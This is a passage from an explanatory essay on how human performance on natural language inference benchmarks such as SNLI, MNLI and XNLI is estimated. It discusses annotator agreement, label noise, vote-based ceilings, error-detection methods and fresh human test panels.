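So far every test label has been the result of a vote, but many datasets have only one label per test item. The best strategy is still to give the population majority label, which matches the label of one randomly chosen person with probability *p*. The best expected score is therefore the mean of *p*, or 0.6 × 0.97 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 86.2% in the 60/40 mixture. Inoshita gives the same expression as the exact limit for single labels, and treats majority-vote labels as a separate protocol because mixing the two leads to contradictory results.

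Single-annotator agreement estimates this quantity by using the average share of the five votes that went to the winning label in place of the average share of the population that would choose the most popular one. The estimate is too high (88.0% against 86.2%) because the largest share in a small sample tends to exceed the largest share in the population. For example, if a pair divides people exactly in half, *p* is 0.50, but five voters cannot split evenly, so the winning label gets 69% of the votes on average.

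The 89% figure slightly overestimates the best accuracy a machine could reach if a single worker had labeled each SNLI test pair. SNLI's test labels are the majority vote of five workers, so the figure does not estimate the highest possible score on SNLI itself.

Raw agreement between two annotators, which is one annotator's score against another's label, is even lower. In the 60/40 mixture it is 79.7%, the average of p² + (1 − p)². A higher score is possible even when each test label is a single vote, because a person who always chose the population's majority label would get 86.2% against the same labels.

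*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with three human coders, first one coder at a time and then using the label that at least two of the three had chosen. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected statistic similar to kappa. Switching to the majority label raised the models' agreement with the coders by 0.08 on average, even though the models' answers were the same both times.

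### The belief that agreement caps machines

The idea that people's agreement with each other limits what a machine can score is much older than SNLI. In *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs*, Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992) used human judges' agreement as the upper bound for programs that identify which meaning of a word like "interest" a sentence uses. In an earlier study by the psychologist Julia Jorgensen, nine people had sorted sentences by word sense and agreed only 68% of the time. A program could score 75% by always guessing a word's most common sense, so the task left no room to show progress. Gale and colleagues replaced it with an easier question, whether two passages used a word in the same sense, and reported 96.8% agreement.

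The 68% is agreement between people, while the 96.8% is the average rate at which five judges matched the majority opinion of those same five. The second figure is therefore single-annotator agreement, inflated because each judge's own vote counts toward the majority. The easier task surely accounts for most of the difference between the figures, but some of it comes from how agreement was measured.

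Gale and colleagues described a limit on the ability to measure performance, not on performance itself. Later writers dropped this qualification. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, collected six statements of the belief that agreement limits machine performance, including one that average agreement figures "should be seen as upper bounds on the accuracy of any classifier". They searched for the source of the idea and hired a professional literature search service to do the same. Neither search found one, and none of the papers that asserted the limit cited anything for it.

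They then looked for counterexamples and found 20 systems in six papers that scored higher than the annotators' agreement. The tasks included finding medical terms in clinical notes, putting events in patients' records in order, and detecting lies in courtroom testimony, where people do little better than chance. For these systems, the median annotator agreement was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.836.

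Twenty cases are enough to refute a universal claim if the comparisons are fair, but some of these are shaky. Most of the papers compared agreement with F1, a score that balances missed items against false alarms, and the two are equivalent only when chance agreement is close to zero. Boguslav and Cohen also argue that the results can't be noise because systems scored higher on tasks where annotators agreed more, but easy tasks would raise both numbers even if every small win over the annotators were luck. A better reason to believe the counterexamples is that the formulas predict them. In the patient-records task, a third person settled the annotators' disagreements to make the final labels. Those labels were therefore more reliable than either annotator's, and a good system should have scored above the annotators' agreement with each other.

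Many people still believed that annotator agreement was the ceiling on machine performance. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found this belief in later research papers, university lectures and textbook slides, and noted that Boguslav and Cohen's paper had been cited only seven times. They aimed to show by simulation that the belief is false even in the simplest case.

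In the first experiment, each item is a single number *x*, drawn from a bell curve around zero. Two simulated annotators label it "yes" with a probability that rises smoothly with *x* and is one half at *x* = 0. Each annotator labels half of 1,000 training items, and both label the same 100 test items. A simple statistical model (logistic regression) learns from the training labels and is then scored against each annotator's test labels. Over 100 repetitions, the annotators' F1 against each other averaged 0.58, and the model's F1 against the annotators averaged 0.67.

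Both figures follow from the formulas for single-vote labels. For items generated this way, an annotator's expected agreement with the label, *p*² + (1 − *p*)², averages about 0.59, and the highest possible score, *p*, averages about 0.67. The model reached that ceiling because it learned which answer was more likely for each *x* and always gave it, while the annotators disagreed with each other at random.

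Real annotators may be less erratic and less alike than the simulated ones, and real models may be less well matched to the task, so the second experiment varied these assumptions. The annotators could have different thresholds for saying "yes" and could be more or less consistent. They could also respond to a second property of the item that the model couldn't see, with a weight of zero, a quarter or a half of the first one's. The model either always gave its best guess or, like the annotators, answered at random in proportion to its own probabilities. The experiment ran 400 simulations of each of the 54 combinations.

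The model beat the annotators' agreement in 46 of the 54 conditions. In seven of the eight exceptions, the model answered at random, which removed its main advantage. In the eighth, the annotators were highly consistent, shared the same threshold and put the most weight on the property hidden from the model. Differences between the annotators' thresholds helped the model, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than they were to each other. The model also beat their agreement under the conditions the paper considers most realistic, with a kappa of 0.61 between annotators, slightly different thresholds and a small influence from the hidden property.

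Richie and colleagues admit that their simulations are simple enough for the result to look obvious. The more important limitation is that they assume two annotators' deviations are independent once the item is fixed. They also assume that each item has a right answer, meaning the label annotators are more likely to give, and that a model can mostly work it out from the features it sees. When the property hidden from the model mattered more, the model's lead shrank and sometimes vanished. Language models of the early 2010s were probably in that position on text like SNLI's, which would explain why annotator agreement looked like a ceiling for so long.

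*Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) proposes simulating both the true labels and a human's predictions to find the highest score a dataset can support. It argues that a classifier that outscores a reasonable model of a human can't be assumed to be better, because it may have learned noise in that particular dataset. This is true above the highest achievable score, where extra matches with the gold labels can only come from luck or from quirks of the people who made them. But the argument doesn't hold if the model of a human is one annotator working alone, because a classifier can legitimately score higher than that, by up to ten points on the 60/40 mixture.

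Scoring above agreement is also less impressive than it sounds on items that people dispute. *Beyond correlation* points out that when two people give different labels, a random third label cannot agree with them less than they agree with each other. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), a study of language models that grade code summaries, GPT-4-turbo appeared to outdo the human raters on the summaries the raters disagreed about. When the researchers compared one held-out human rater with the rest of the panel in the same way, that rater showed the same apparent advantage.

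### When annotators share a mistake

All of the formulas assume that annotators make errors independently. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority of a larger group is more often right, and the majority of a very large group is almost never wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why the claim about very large groups is unrealistic. People who never speak to each other can still make the same error, because they share evidence, language, habits of thought or surroundings. On a misleading question most of them are wrong, and adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. If each voter has a 30% chance of being right, a majority of five is right 16% of the time.

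SNLI's workers all saw the same instructions and examples, so they could easily make the same mistake. By strict logic, all five votes on the soccer pair were wrong, because the males might have been boys rather than men. A hundred more workers would probably have voted the same way.

No analysis of vote splits can detect that most annotators chose the wrong label, because the split would be the same if they had chosen the right one. Suppose that in the 60/40 mixture, 3% of all pairs are easy ones that 97% of people label incorrectly. The splits are unchanged, and so is the 93.5% ceiling, which is defined by the label most people would choose. But a person who gave the true answer on those pairs and the majority label on the rest would score only 90.5%, 3 points below someone who gave the majority label on every pair.

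Xu and colleagues proved that a model's agreement with the gold labels is a lower bound on its true accuracy, but only if, on the items where the gold label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the true label than any particular wrong one. They checked their assumptions on two tasks with known answers, in which ten workers judged which colour or shape was most common in each of 100 generated images. The assumptions held, but the workers' successes were slightly correlated even on these tasks. On shapes, a worker was right 54.2% of the time overall, and 58.6% of the time when another worker had been right about the same image.

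Counting shapes is an easy test of the condition on models, because the models in that experiment learned from images whose correct answers were known. A model trained on SNLI learns from half a million labels supplied by the same pool of workers, so it also learns their shared readings. Where those readings are wrong, the model is likely to make the same errors and have them scored as correct. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of trusted labels to check the assumptions. For inference, this would require first settling questions such as whether the males in the soccer game have to be men.

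## Finding the noise in crowdsourced labels

Vote splits show how often SNLI's and MNLI's annotators disagreed but not why, and the cause determines how much each human score falls. If everyone in the 60/40 mixture, including the fresh annotator, picks one of the two labels at random a tenth of the time, single-annotator agreement falls from 88.0% to 84.8% and the fresh annotator's score from 83.6% to 79.6%. The achievable ceiling drops only from 93.5% to 92.1%, because the other votes usually overrule a guess.

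Now suppose every worker is careful, but a vague instruction splits people 60 to 40 on a pair that would otherwise have split them 90 to 10. On that pair, a fresh annotator's expected score falls from 89% to 54%, and the ceiling from 99% to 68%. Voting helps much less here because the population itself is split.

### Careless workers

For SNLI's validation round, Bowman and colleagues first admitted only workers with a very high approval rate, the share of a worker's past tasks that clients accepted. Some of these workers still guessed at random, so the team switched to its closed group of about 30 trusted workers. They added four labels to each of 56,951 pairs, for a total of about 228,000 labels, or an average of about 7,600 per worker.

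Such a small group is easy to check, but its members cast four of the five votes on almost every pair, so the gold labels largely reflect how they read. A careful outsider who draws the line between "definitely" and "might be" slightly differently will score lower against these labels.

Williams and colleagues tied their $1 bonus to control questions, which are pairs whose answers the researchers have already settled. They had about 400 of these pairs with four labels each, or about 1,600 labels to check. If all 387 workers on the project had shared the validation equally, each would have labeled about four control pairs.

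Four control questions are too few to identify a guesser, because a guesser has an 11% chance of getting at least three right. With ten questions and a pass mark of seven, a guesser passes 2% of the time, and a worker who labels 90% of pairs correctly fails about 1% of the time. Someone who guesses on half the pairs still passes 43% of the time. The MNLI bonus therefore probably worked more as an incentive than as a filter.

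A bonus for matching the researchers' labels removes some honest disagreement from the data along with the carelessness, because a worker who finds two labels defensible earns more by choosing the one the researchers probably chose. Nie and colleagues created the same pressure by warning workers that an automatic detector would estimate their accuracy and might disqualify them.

Control questions should be pairs on which careful workers agree. If careful workers split 60 to 40 on a control pair, the 40% in the minority will fail it. Guessing is easiest to spot on clear pairs, where a guesser gives labels that no reader would defend.

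### Unclear instructions

Careful workers can also disagree because nobody told them which rule to apply. The standard example is a pair of sentences about boats sinking in the Pacific and the Atlantic, which SNLI tried to settle by having workers imagine a single photo. *Explaining Simple Natural Language Inference* (Kalouli, Buis and colleagues, 2019) tested whether detailed guidelines prevent such disagreement. Twelve graduate students labeled 224 pairs from SICK, an older corpus built from picture captions, and justified each label. Three students judged each pair in each direction.

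The guidelines told the students to treat the first sentence as a photo caption and to assume that a man in red pants who walks in one sentence is the same man in red pants who runs in the other. The students still confused contradiction with neutral. In one pair, two sumo wrestlers fight in the first sentence and a man rides a water toy in the second. The pair was labeled a contradiction because "the subjects and activities are completely different". Kalouli and colleagues think it should be neutral, because the second sentence has nothing to do with the first.

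SNLI's annotators probably assumed that the two sentences in a pair describe the same scene. In one of the corpus's printed examples, the premise has a black race car starting up in front of a crowd, the hypothesis has a man driving down a lonely road, and all five annotators chose contradiction. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* that the label would probably be neutral if the sentences could describe different scenes. If annotators settle on the same convention, neither agreement nor the estimated ceiling on human performance falls, and nobody can tell from the votes that the label depends on a convention. If they settle on different ones, both figures fall.

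Chen and colleagues also estimated how often this matters. They sampled 500 SNLI and 500 MNLI pairs from the disputed pairs that Nie and colleagues had relabelled, and judged that in about 47% and 46% of them, respectively, it was unclear whether both sentences referred to the same things. The share in the full corpora is probably lower. They also argue that unclear reference makes people waver between contradiction and neutral, but their evidence is weak. They measured wavering by the correlation between the vote counts for the two labels, and the SNLI figures in their table suggest the opposite.

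*Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (2018) asked workers three yes/no questions instead of having them choose one of the three labels. The questions were whether the sentences describe the same event, whether the second adds information, and whether it is ungrammatical. A "no" to the event question makes the pair a contradiction. Otherwise, new information makes it neutral, and no new information makes it an entailment.

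The estimated human performance was 94.1%, compared with about 88% for SNLI by the same method. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because three workers labelled each pair instead of SNLI's five, and own-vote bias is larger in small groups. Three people voting at random would match their own majority 71% of the time, compared with 65% for five. The pairs were also simpler than SNLI's.

#### The meanings of "neutral"

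Annotators agree least about neutral, and part of the reason may be that the label has more than one meaning. Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023), in *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another*, note that SNLI and MNLI describe neutral as what "might be" true or correct, while other corpora describe it as "neither". They distinguish a true neutral, where an annotator finds no strong reason for entailment or contradiction, from a conflicting neutral, where the annotator finds strong reasons for both. One of their SNLI examples depends on whether two embracing people are facing each other or one is holding the other from behind, and its five votes produced no gold label.

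To test the distinction, Nighojkar and colleagues trained five language models on versions of the data with a fourth label. In one version, the extra label covered all low-agreement pairs. In the others, it covered only those of one type, such as neutral. The models did worst with the catch-all label. This suggests that disputed pairs don't form one natural group, but it is only indirect evidence for two kinds of neutral, because the study used vote splits as a proxy for the annotators' reasons. Nighojkar and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons themselves might be a better basis.

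A sliding scale doesn't remove the problem. For the UNLI corpus, workers used a slider from "impossible" to "very likely" to rate how likely SNLI hypotheses were. Ratings of neutral pairs covered the whole range and clustered near zero, as if some workers treated "doesn't follow" and "impossible" as the same. In one pair, the premise describes a woman sitting on a ledge and the hypothesis describes a man sitting on a ledge. Four of the five SNLI annotators chose contradiction, but the average slider rating was 0.88.

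### Text damaged in translation

Translated benchmarks usually keep the original labels. If the translation changes or garbles a sentence, the gold label still describes the original text, which the new readers never see. XNLI contains 7,500 pairs in the style of MNLI, which human translators put into other languages, including Chinese. Hu and colleagues mixed 200 of the Chinese pairs with 200 from their own corpus and had students label them. None of the students had written any of the hypotheses. The majority vote of five students matched the XNLI label on 67% of the translated pairs.

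The native Chinese pairs are the fairest comparison, and the students' majority label matched the existing label on 84% of them. The damage therefore lowers the match rate by about 17 points, from 84% to 67%. Hu and colleagues compare the 67% with 88.2%, the lowest rate in their main validation round, but in that round the label from the pair's own writer was one of the five votes.

The students could also mark a pair as unrelated. This was the majority label for 8.5% of the translated pairs and none of the native ones. The students left 22 notes saying that a translated pair was incomprehensible, compared with four for the native pairs. One translated premise reads, when translated back into English, "run Slient, run Deep, run answer".

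Translation may not explain the whole gap. At least three of five annotators agreed on a label for 93.0% of XNLI's English pairs, compared with 98.2% of MNLI's, so the XNLI pairs were harder to agree on even before translation. *KLUE* reports that in a check by XNLI's own creators, annotators matched the label on 85% of the English pairs and 83% of the translated ones. Quality may differ between languages, or the checks may have differed in strictness.

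The test pairs in KorNLI, the older Korean corpus, are machine translations of XNLI that professional translators corrected. *KLUE*'s team had four native speakers studying Korean linguistics label 100 of these pairs and 100 from its own corpus, KLUE-NLI, whose sentences were originally written in Korean. The match rates, broken down in the table, were 64.5% for KorNLI and 91.0% for KLUE-NLI.

| How many of the four labels matched gold | KorNLI | KLUE-NLI |
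|---|---|---|
| All four | 38% | 71% |
| Three | 18% | 24% |
| Two | 18% | 3% |
| One | 16% | 2% |
| None | 10% | 0% |

On KorNLI, the annotators chose neutral 57% of the time, although only about a third of the gold labels were neutral. They often said they chose it because they couldn't understand a sentence or tell how the two sentences were related. Someone who always gave the four annotators' most common label would match gold on 56% to 74% of these pairs, depending on how the pairs where two annotators matched gold turned out. The ceiling for Korean readers is therefore low, and hiring more careful annotators wouldn't raise it much.

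KLUE-NLI's better result is also partly due to how its workers were selected and trained. The team chose its validators from 2,604 applicants, of whom 684 passed a test, and trained the 11 writers in advance.

Damaged text does less harm when annotators see the damaged version, because they can still agree that nothing follows from a premise they can't make sense of. In one MNLI pair, the premise is the fragment "profit rather" and the hypothesis is that our profit has not been good. Only three of the five original annotators chose neutral, but 90 of 100 later annotators did.

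### Ten reasons for disagreement

Annotators still disagree on some pairs even when the instructions are clear and the text is clean. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, looked for the sources of disagreement in MNLI. They examined 450 of the pairs that Nie and colleagues had relabelled 100 times each. One linguist developed categories of disagreement from 400 of these pairs, then trained a second linguist. Both labelled the remaining 50, plus 60 other MNLI pairs that had no gold label. None of these 110 pairs required a new category.

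The table lists the ten reasons, and a pair can have more than one. The last column gives the share of pairs on which at least 80 of the 100 annotators agreed despite the possible source of disagreement.

| Reason | Example | Pairs | Still agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In the sentences** | | | |
| Word meaning | Do "technological advances" include advances in electronics? | 124 | 17.7% |
| Implicature (what a speaker suggests without saying it) | If "some of the most authentic" papyrus is sold in one place, is some sold elsewhere? | 24 | 12.5% |
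| Presupposition | Does "What changed?" contradict "Nothing changed"? | 12 | 0% |
| Likely but uncertain inference | Sir James nods. Does he agree? | 165 | 13.3% |
| Broken text | "profit rather" | 22 | 22.7% |
| **In the guidelines** | | | |
| Same person or event | Are the two prime ministers the same man? | 75 | 14.7% |
| Time | Is the hypothesis about the time before or after a product's release? | 12 | 25.0% |
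| Question as hypothesis | Can a question be true or false? | 15 | 20.0% |
| **In the annotators' habits** | | | |
| Ignoring a small addition | The hypothesis adds "said the report" | 51 | 25.5% |
| Many shared words | If something sounds convincing when townsfolk say it, do they find it convincing? | 8 | 0% |

Of the 508 reasons assigned for disagreement, 68% concern the sentences, 20% the guidelines and 12% the annotators' habits. Better instructions can directly address only the guideline problems. The rest would mostly persist and would lower both single-annotator agreement and the ceiling.

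The same vote split can have different causes. Annotators who disagree about whether Sir James agrees may all think it is about 70% likely, with some rounding up to entailment and others down to neutral. Those who disagree about the product release may each be quite sure of the answer but have different moments in mind. More context would help with the timing, but a reader who knows the whole scene may still have to guess whether a nod means agreement.

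The linguists found no source of disagreement in 11 of the first 400 pairs. In one of these, the premise says "you can't do that in a skirt", the hypothesis says "You can do anything in a skirt", and 74 of 100 annotators chose contradiction. On average, 84 of the 100 annotators agreed on these 11 pairs. The close splits among the original five votes probably came from slips or bad luck.

The habits are harder to classify. In the example with "said the report", 97 of 100 annotators chose entailment, although the premise doesn't mention a report. By strict logic, all 97 are wrong. But an annotation error is a label that the annotator would withdraw on reflection, and nobody asked these annotators whether they would withdraw theirs.

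### Asking annotators to check their own labels

In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) gave 500 MNLI pairs, drawn at random from Nie and colleagues' collection, to four annotators, who were master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author. In the first round, each annotator gave every pair one or more labels and wrote a sentence explaining each label, or answered "I don't know". This produced 1,933 labels with explanations.

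The second round began at least a month later. Each annotator saw all the anonymized explanations for a pair, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label on a pair as valid if at least one annotator who gave it accepted their own explanation for it, and as an error otherwise.

In one pair, the premise is that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator had chosen entailment, with the explanation "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", and all four annotators rejected this in the second round. Another had chosen contradiction because the premise gives the price in cents, not dollars. That annotator withdrew the label, although two of the others found the explanation acceptable. Both labels count as errors, so only neutral remains.

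| | Before checking | Kept by the annotators who gave them | Accepted by at least two of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels with explanations | 1,933 | 1,712 | 1,601 |
| Distinct labels on the 500 pairs | 878 | 749 | 642 |
| Average labels per pair | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The annotators withdrew 221 of their 1,933 explanations (11.4%). Of the 878 distinct labels, 129 (14.7%) were errors. The error rate was 25% for contradiction, 20% for entailment and only 6% for neutral. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report that 188 of the 500 pairs contained self-identified errors, but 129 erroneous labels can't cover 188 pairs. The 188 probably counts every pair on which someone withdrew an explanation, even if another annotator stood by the same label.

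Before checking, the pairs had 378 labels beyond the one each would have if all its annotators agreed. About two-thirds of these extra labels remained after the annotators reviewed their own work, and well over a third remained after the other annotators judged that work. Most of the apparent noise on these pairs is therefore label variation.

These rates don't apply to MNLI as a whole, because the 500 pairs come from the disputed part of the corpus, where the original votes split 3–2 or 3–1–1. Unanimous pairs presumably contain fewer errors. Unlike the crowdworkers who made the gold labels, the annotators were trained linguists who could give a pair several labels. The linguists may have withdrawn some labels because someone else's explanation persuaded them, and kept others out of stubbornness.

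The method is slow. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or about 20 minutes of work per pair. At that rate, SNLI's 9,824 test pairs would take about 3,200 hours.

#### Different labels for the same reason

Researchers have also used the explanations to study how people reach their labels. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts VariErr's explanations into eight types of reasoning, such as word meaning, background knowledge, and information missing from the premise. It does the same for LiveNLI, a set of 122 MNLI pairs, each with explanations from at least ten crowdworkers.

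Sometimes two annotators pointed to the same missing information, but one labeled the pair neutral and the other labeled it a contradiction. They understood the sentences in much the same way but disagreed about what the labels mean. Other annotators chose the same label for different reasons. On a scale where 1 means identical types of reasoning, the average overlap when all four annotators chose the same label was 0.76 in VariErr and 0.62 in LiveNLI. When they split two against two, it was still 0.56 and 0.60.

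Individual annotators also have steady preferences for certain labels. Neutral made up nearly 60% of one VariErr annotator's labels and 44% of another's, although both labelled the same pairs. In a pool as small as SNLI's 30 trusted workers, a few annotators with such preferences could noticeably shift the gold labels.

### Automatic error detectors

Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether cheaper methods could find the 129 errors. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. They scored the rankings by average precision, which is high when the errors are near the top. A random order scores 14.7.

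| Method | What it needs | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata archaeology | A model trained on the labels, and known errors for half the pairs | 17.7 | 18 |
| Data maps | A model trained on the labels | 22.8 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 | Written explanations | 17.6 | 21 |
| GPT-4 | Written explanations | 31.3 | 46 |
| Vote count, crowdworkers | 100 labels per pair | 32.5 | 35 |
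| Vote count, VariErr annotators | Four people's labels | 40.8 | 42 |
| Other annotators' judgements | Explanations and a second round | 46.5 | 47 |
| VariErr vote count, with ties broken by data maps | Four people's labels and a trained model | 50.4 | – |

Data maps record the probability a model gives each label after each pass through the training data. A label that keeps getting a low probability may be an error. Metadata archaeology uses the same records but compares them with those of labels already known to be errors. Both methods did only slightly better than chance on their own, probably because models also give low probability to labels based on an unusual but defensible reading.

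Weber-Genzel and colleagues conclude from the vote counts that a few trained annotators are better at finding errors than 100 crowdworkers. But the comparison favours the trained annotators because the errors were in their own labels. A label counts as an error when every annotator who gave it withdraws it, so a label from one annotator needs only one withdrawal and a label from all four needs four. A low vote count therefore predicts an error partly because of how the study defines errors.

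GPT-4, a 2023 model, found almost as many errors in its top 100 as the other annotators did, but it had access to the explanations. Newer models would probably do better. However, SNLI and MNLI have no explanations from their validators, so nobody can run this method on the labels that set their gold standard.

### Weighting workers by reliability

Another approach is to score the workers instead of the labels. *SherLIiC* (2019), a benchmark for inferences between short statements about events, gave each worker a trust score equal to the share of their answers that matched the majority. The team excluded workers who scored below 0.8 and collected replacement labels until each item had at least five. This method requires no expert answers, but it needs several labels per item and a record of who gave each one.

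The score is unreliable for workers who have labeled few examples. In the 60/40 mixture, an average worker matches the gold label 88% of the time when their own vote counts toward it. After 20 labels, about one such worker in 12 would fall below 0.8 by chance. The rule also raises agreement automatically because it removes the workers who disagreed most.

Dawid and Skene's model, from 1979, uses the same information more fully. For each worker, it estimates how often they give each label when the true label is entailment, neutral or contradiction. The calculation goes back and forth between workers and items:

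1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at each item's true label.
2. Compare each worker's labels with these guesses to estimate the worker's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate how probable each label is for each item, giving more weight to reliable workers.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

In an example from Sheng and colleagues, three labellers are right 65%, 80% and 95% of the time on a two-label task. If the best labeller disagrees with the other two, that labeller's accuracy gives odds of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 to 1 for their answer, and the other two together give odds of (0.80 / 0.20) × (0.65 / 0.35) = 7.4 to 1 against it. The model therefore gives the best labeller's answer odds of about 2.6 to 1. Across all items, the model gives the right label 95% of the time, compared with 91% for a simple majority. It can also correct for a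 worker's habits, such as often answering neutral when the true label is entailment.

Estimating these rates takes many labels from each worker on items that other workers have also labelled. SNLI's 30 trusted workers gave enough labels. Outside researchers also need to know which worker gave each label, but MNLI's release lists the five labels on each pair without worker numbers. Jiang and de Marneffe note that this omission is common. Without worker numbers, outside researchers can recount MNLI's votes but can't reweight them by worker.

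### The objection to cleaning

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that every item has one true label and that a worker who chooses a different one has made an error. A worker who reads strictly might label the soccer pair neutral because the males could be boys. The model would estimate that this worker often confuses entailment with neutral and give their votes less weight, even though the worker would stand by the label if asked.

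Nighojkar and colleagues similarly object that dropping pairs without a gold label treats disagreement as noise when it may reflect two good readings. The VariErr results support this objection. Of the 100 labels that GPT-4 found most suspicious, 46 were errors, and at least 43 of the others were valid labels on pairs with more than one valid label. Deleting all 100 would therefore remove nearly as much label variation as error.

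Removing disputed pairs also inflates the estimate of human performance, as it did for the corpus of photographs. Deleting half of the hard pairs in the 60/40 mixture would raise a fresh annotator's score from 83.6% to 88.6% and the ceiling from 93.5% to 95.9%. Model scores would probably rise too, so a human score measured after cleaning is comparable only to model scores on the same cleaned pairs.

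The objection doesn't justify keeping every label. The VariErr annotators withdrew about one explanation in nine, and a label that its own annotator rejects isn't evidence of a second reading. Kalouli and colleagues recommend collecting a justification with each label, so that someone can at least check the label later. The UNLI team released too little, publishing only the average slider rating for each pair, so a score of 0.5 could mean that two people chose the middle or that they chose opposite ends.

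## Testing a fresh panel of people

Every estimate so far has reused the votes that produced the gold labels. The alternative is to hire people who had no part in the labelling, give them the test and mark their answers. This removes own-vote bias and measures how people answer instead of assuming how a population would divide. Nangia and Bowman did this for all nine GLUE tasks, and several later tests of human performance on inference copy their procedure.

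### The procedure and the scores

1. Write short instructions that explain the labels and give examples, and a page of frequently asked questions that tells workers whether the labels are equally common.
2. Have each worker label 20 random development examples, five to a page. A button reveals the correct answers and shows the worker's mistakes in red.
3. Admit the workers who get at least 65% right.
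4. Draw 500 random examples from the test set and collect a label for each from five different workers.
5. Take the majority vote. If two labels tie, as they did on about 2% of MNLI pairs, use the one that is more common in the development set.
6. Score the result against the gold labels. GLUE keeps its test labels secret, so Nangia and Bowman sent their panel's answers to the organizers, who scored them privately.

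Nangia and Bowman recruited people on Hybrid, where MNLI's annotators had also worked, so the two groups were probably similar. Pay averaged $17 an hour for the test and $7.60 for the practice.

MNLI's test set has a matched half, from genres that also appear in the training data, and a mismatched half, from the five genres that don't. RTE, another GLUE task, merges data from four of the early textual entailment challenges, and its labels record only whether the hypothesis follows. The models in the table are BERT, a leading language model at the time, and BigBird, a variant of BERT that led the GLUE leaderboard when the study came out.

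| | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of five | 92.0% | 92.8% | 93.6% |
| BERT | 86.7% | 85.9% | 70.1% |
| BigBird | 87.9% | 87.4% | 85.1% |
| Panel, on pairs where all five agreed | 98.5% | 99.2% | 97.4% |
| BERT, on the same pairs | 96.4% | 90.8% | 73.0% |
| BERT, trained on only 500 pairs | 61.8% | 63.0% | 61.5% |

The panel scored three to four points above MNLI's published agreement of 88.7%, and above the 89.1% that the 60/40 mixture predicts for five fresh annotators. The tie rule can't explain much of the gap. Ties affect about 10 pairs in 500, and a rule that is right half the time gets five of them, so another rule could have changed the score by at most about a point.

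The panel's score also puts bounds on the achievable ceiling. Let *e* be the chance that a five-person vote on a pair goes against the population majority label. If the new panel and the original voters come from the same population and only two labels are in contention, their votes differ when exactly one vote goes against the majority label, which has probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). Because *e* is at most one half, this probability is between *e* and 2*e*, and a third label doesn't change those limits. So a person who always gave the population majority label would miss between half as many pairs as the panel did and the same number. The panel missed 7.6% of pairs, averaged over the two halves of MNLI, so the ceiling is between 92.4% and 96.2%.

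The panel's results show that the ceiling is above 89%, since even the bottom of their margin of error is about 90%. The vote splits alone were not enough to establish this.

### Why the estimate is conservative

Nangia and Bowman call their figures conservative because the workers weren't experts and had only brief instructions and 20 examples, while BERT had learned from 393,000 MNLI pairs. The disadvantage is clearest on a task that asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, where the panel got 80.4% right and BERT 89.3%. The published examples suggest why. Two almost identically worded questions about which of five seasons suits farming best are labeled as different in meaning, but a rambling question about the actual meaning of life is labeled as the same as "What is the meaning of my life?" Nangia and Bowman couldn't find a short rule that matched the labels,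 so they couldn't teach one to the workers.

To check whether vague guidelines had hurt the panel elsewhere, they looked at only the examples on which all five workers agreed. They reasoned that this filter removes both examples that the guidelines leave unclear and examples that are difficult, and that BERT should struggle only with the difficult ones. If the panel gained more than BERT did, the guidelines were probably part of the problem. Across GLUE, the panel's lead over BERT grew from 6.6 to 10.2 points.

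The result on MNLI is ambiguous. When only the unanimous pairs are counted, the panel's lead over BERT shrinks from 5.3 to 2.1 points on the matched half and grows from 6.9 to 8.4 on the mismatched half. Much of this may be chance in small samples, since BERT's scores on the two unanimous subsets differ by 5.6 points but its scores on the full halves differ by only 0.8. The panel's scores on the unanimous subsets, 98.5% and 99.2%, are not better estimates of human performance on MNLI, because those subsets contain only pairs the panel agreed on.

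The panel's 92% is therefore probably too low as an estimate of what well-prepared people could score.

### Who takes the test

Crowdworkers are cheap and resemble the people who made the labels. The argument for experts is that they may make fewer mistakes. GLUE has some evidence for this on a task about whether sentences are grammatical, where linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3 in an earlier study and Nangia and Bowman's crowdworkers scored 66.4. (The scale is a correlation with the gold labels, multiplied by 100.)

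The best test for inference is the one Hu and colleagues ran on OCNLI, their Chinese corpus. They gave five undergraduates and five linguistics PhDs 20 practice pairs, then the answers with explanations, then 300 test pairs.

| | Undergraduates | Linguistics PhDs |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote matched the gold label | 90.3% | 89.3% |
| All five agreed | 55.3% | 60.6% |
| At least four agreed | 82.0% | 83.3% |
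| No majority | 0.7% | 1.0% |

The PhDs agreed with each other more often but matched the gold labels no better. If they differed from the other group only in reading more carefully, their higher agreement should have come with a higher score. A likely explanation is that the test partly measures knowledge of this corpus's labeling conventions. In one OCNLI pair, the premise mentions stories of young couples sitting face to face in a café, and the hypothesis is that the man and the woman are sitting back to back. The gold label is contradiction, by three votes to two. A linguist could reasonably answer neutral, because the two sentences needn't be about the same couple, and four colleagues with the same training might well agree, in which case the panel's unanimous answer would be marked wrong.

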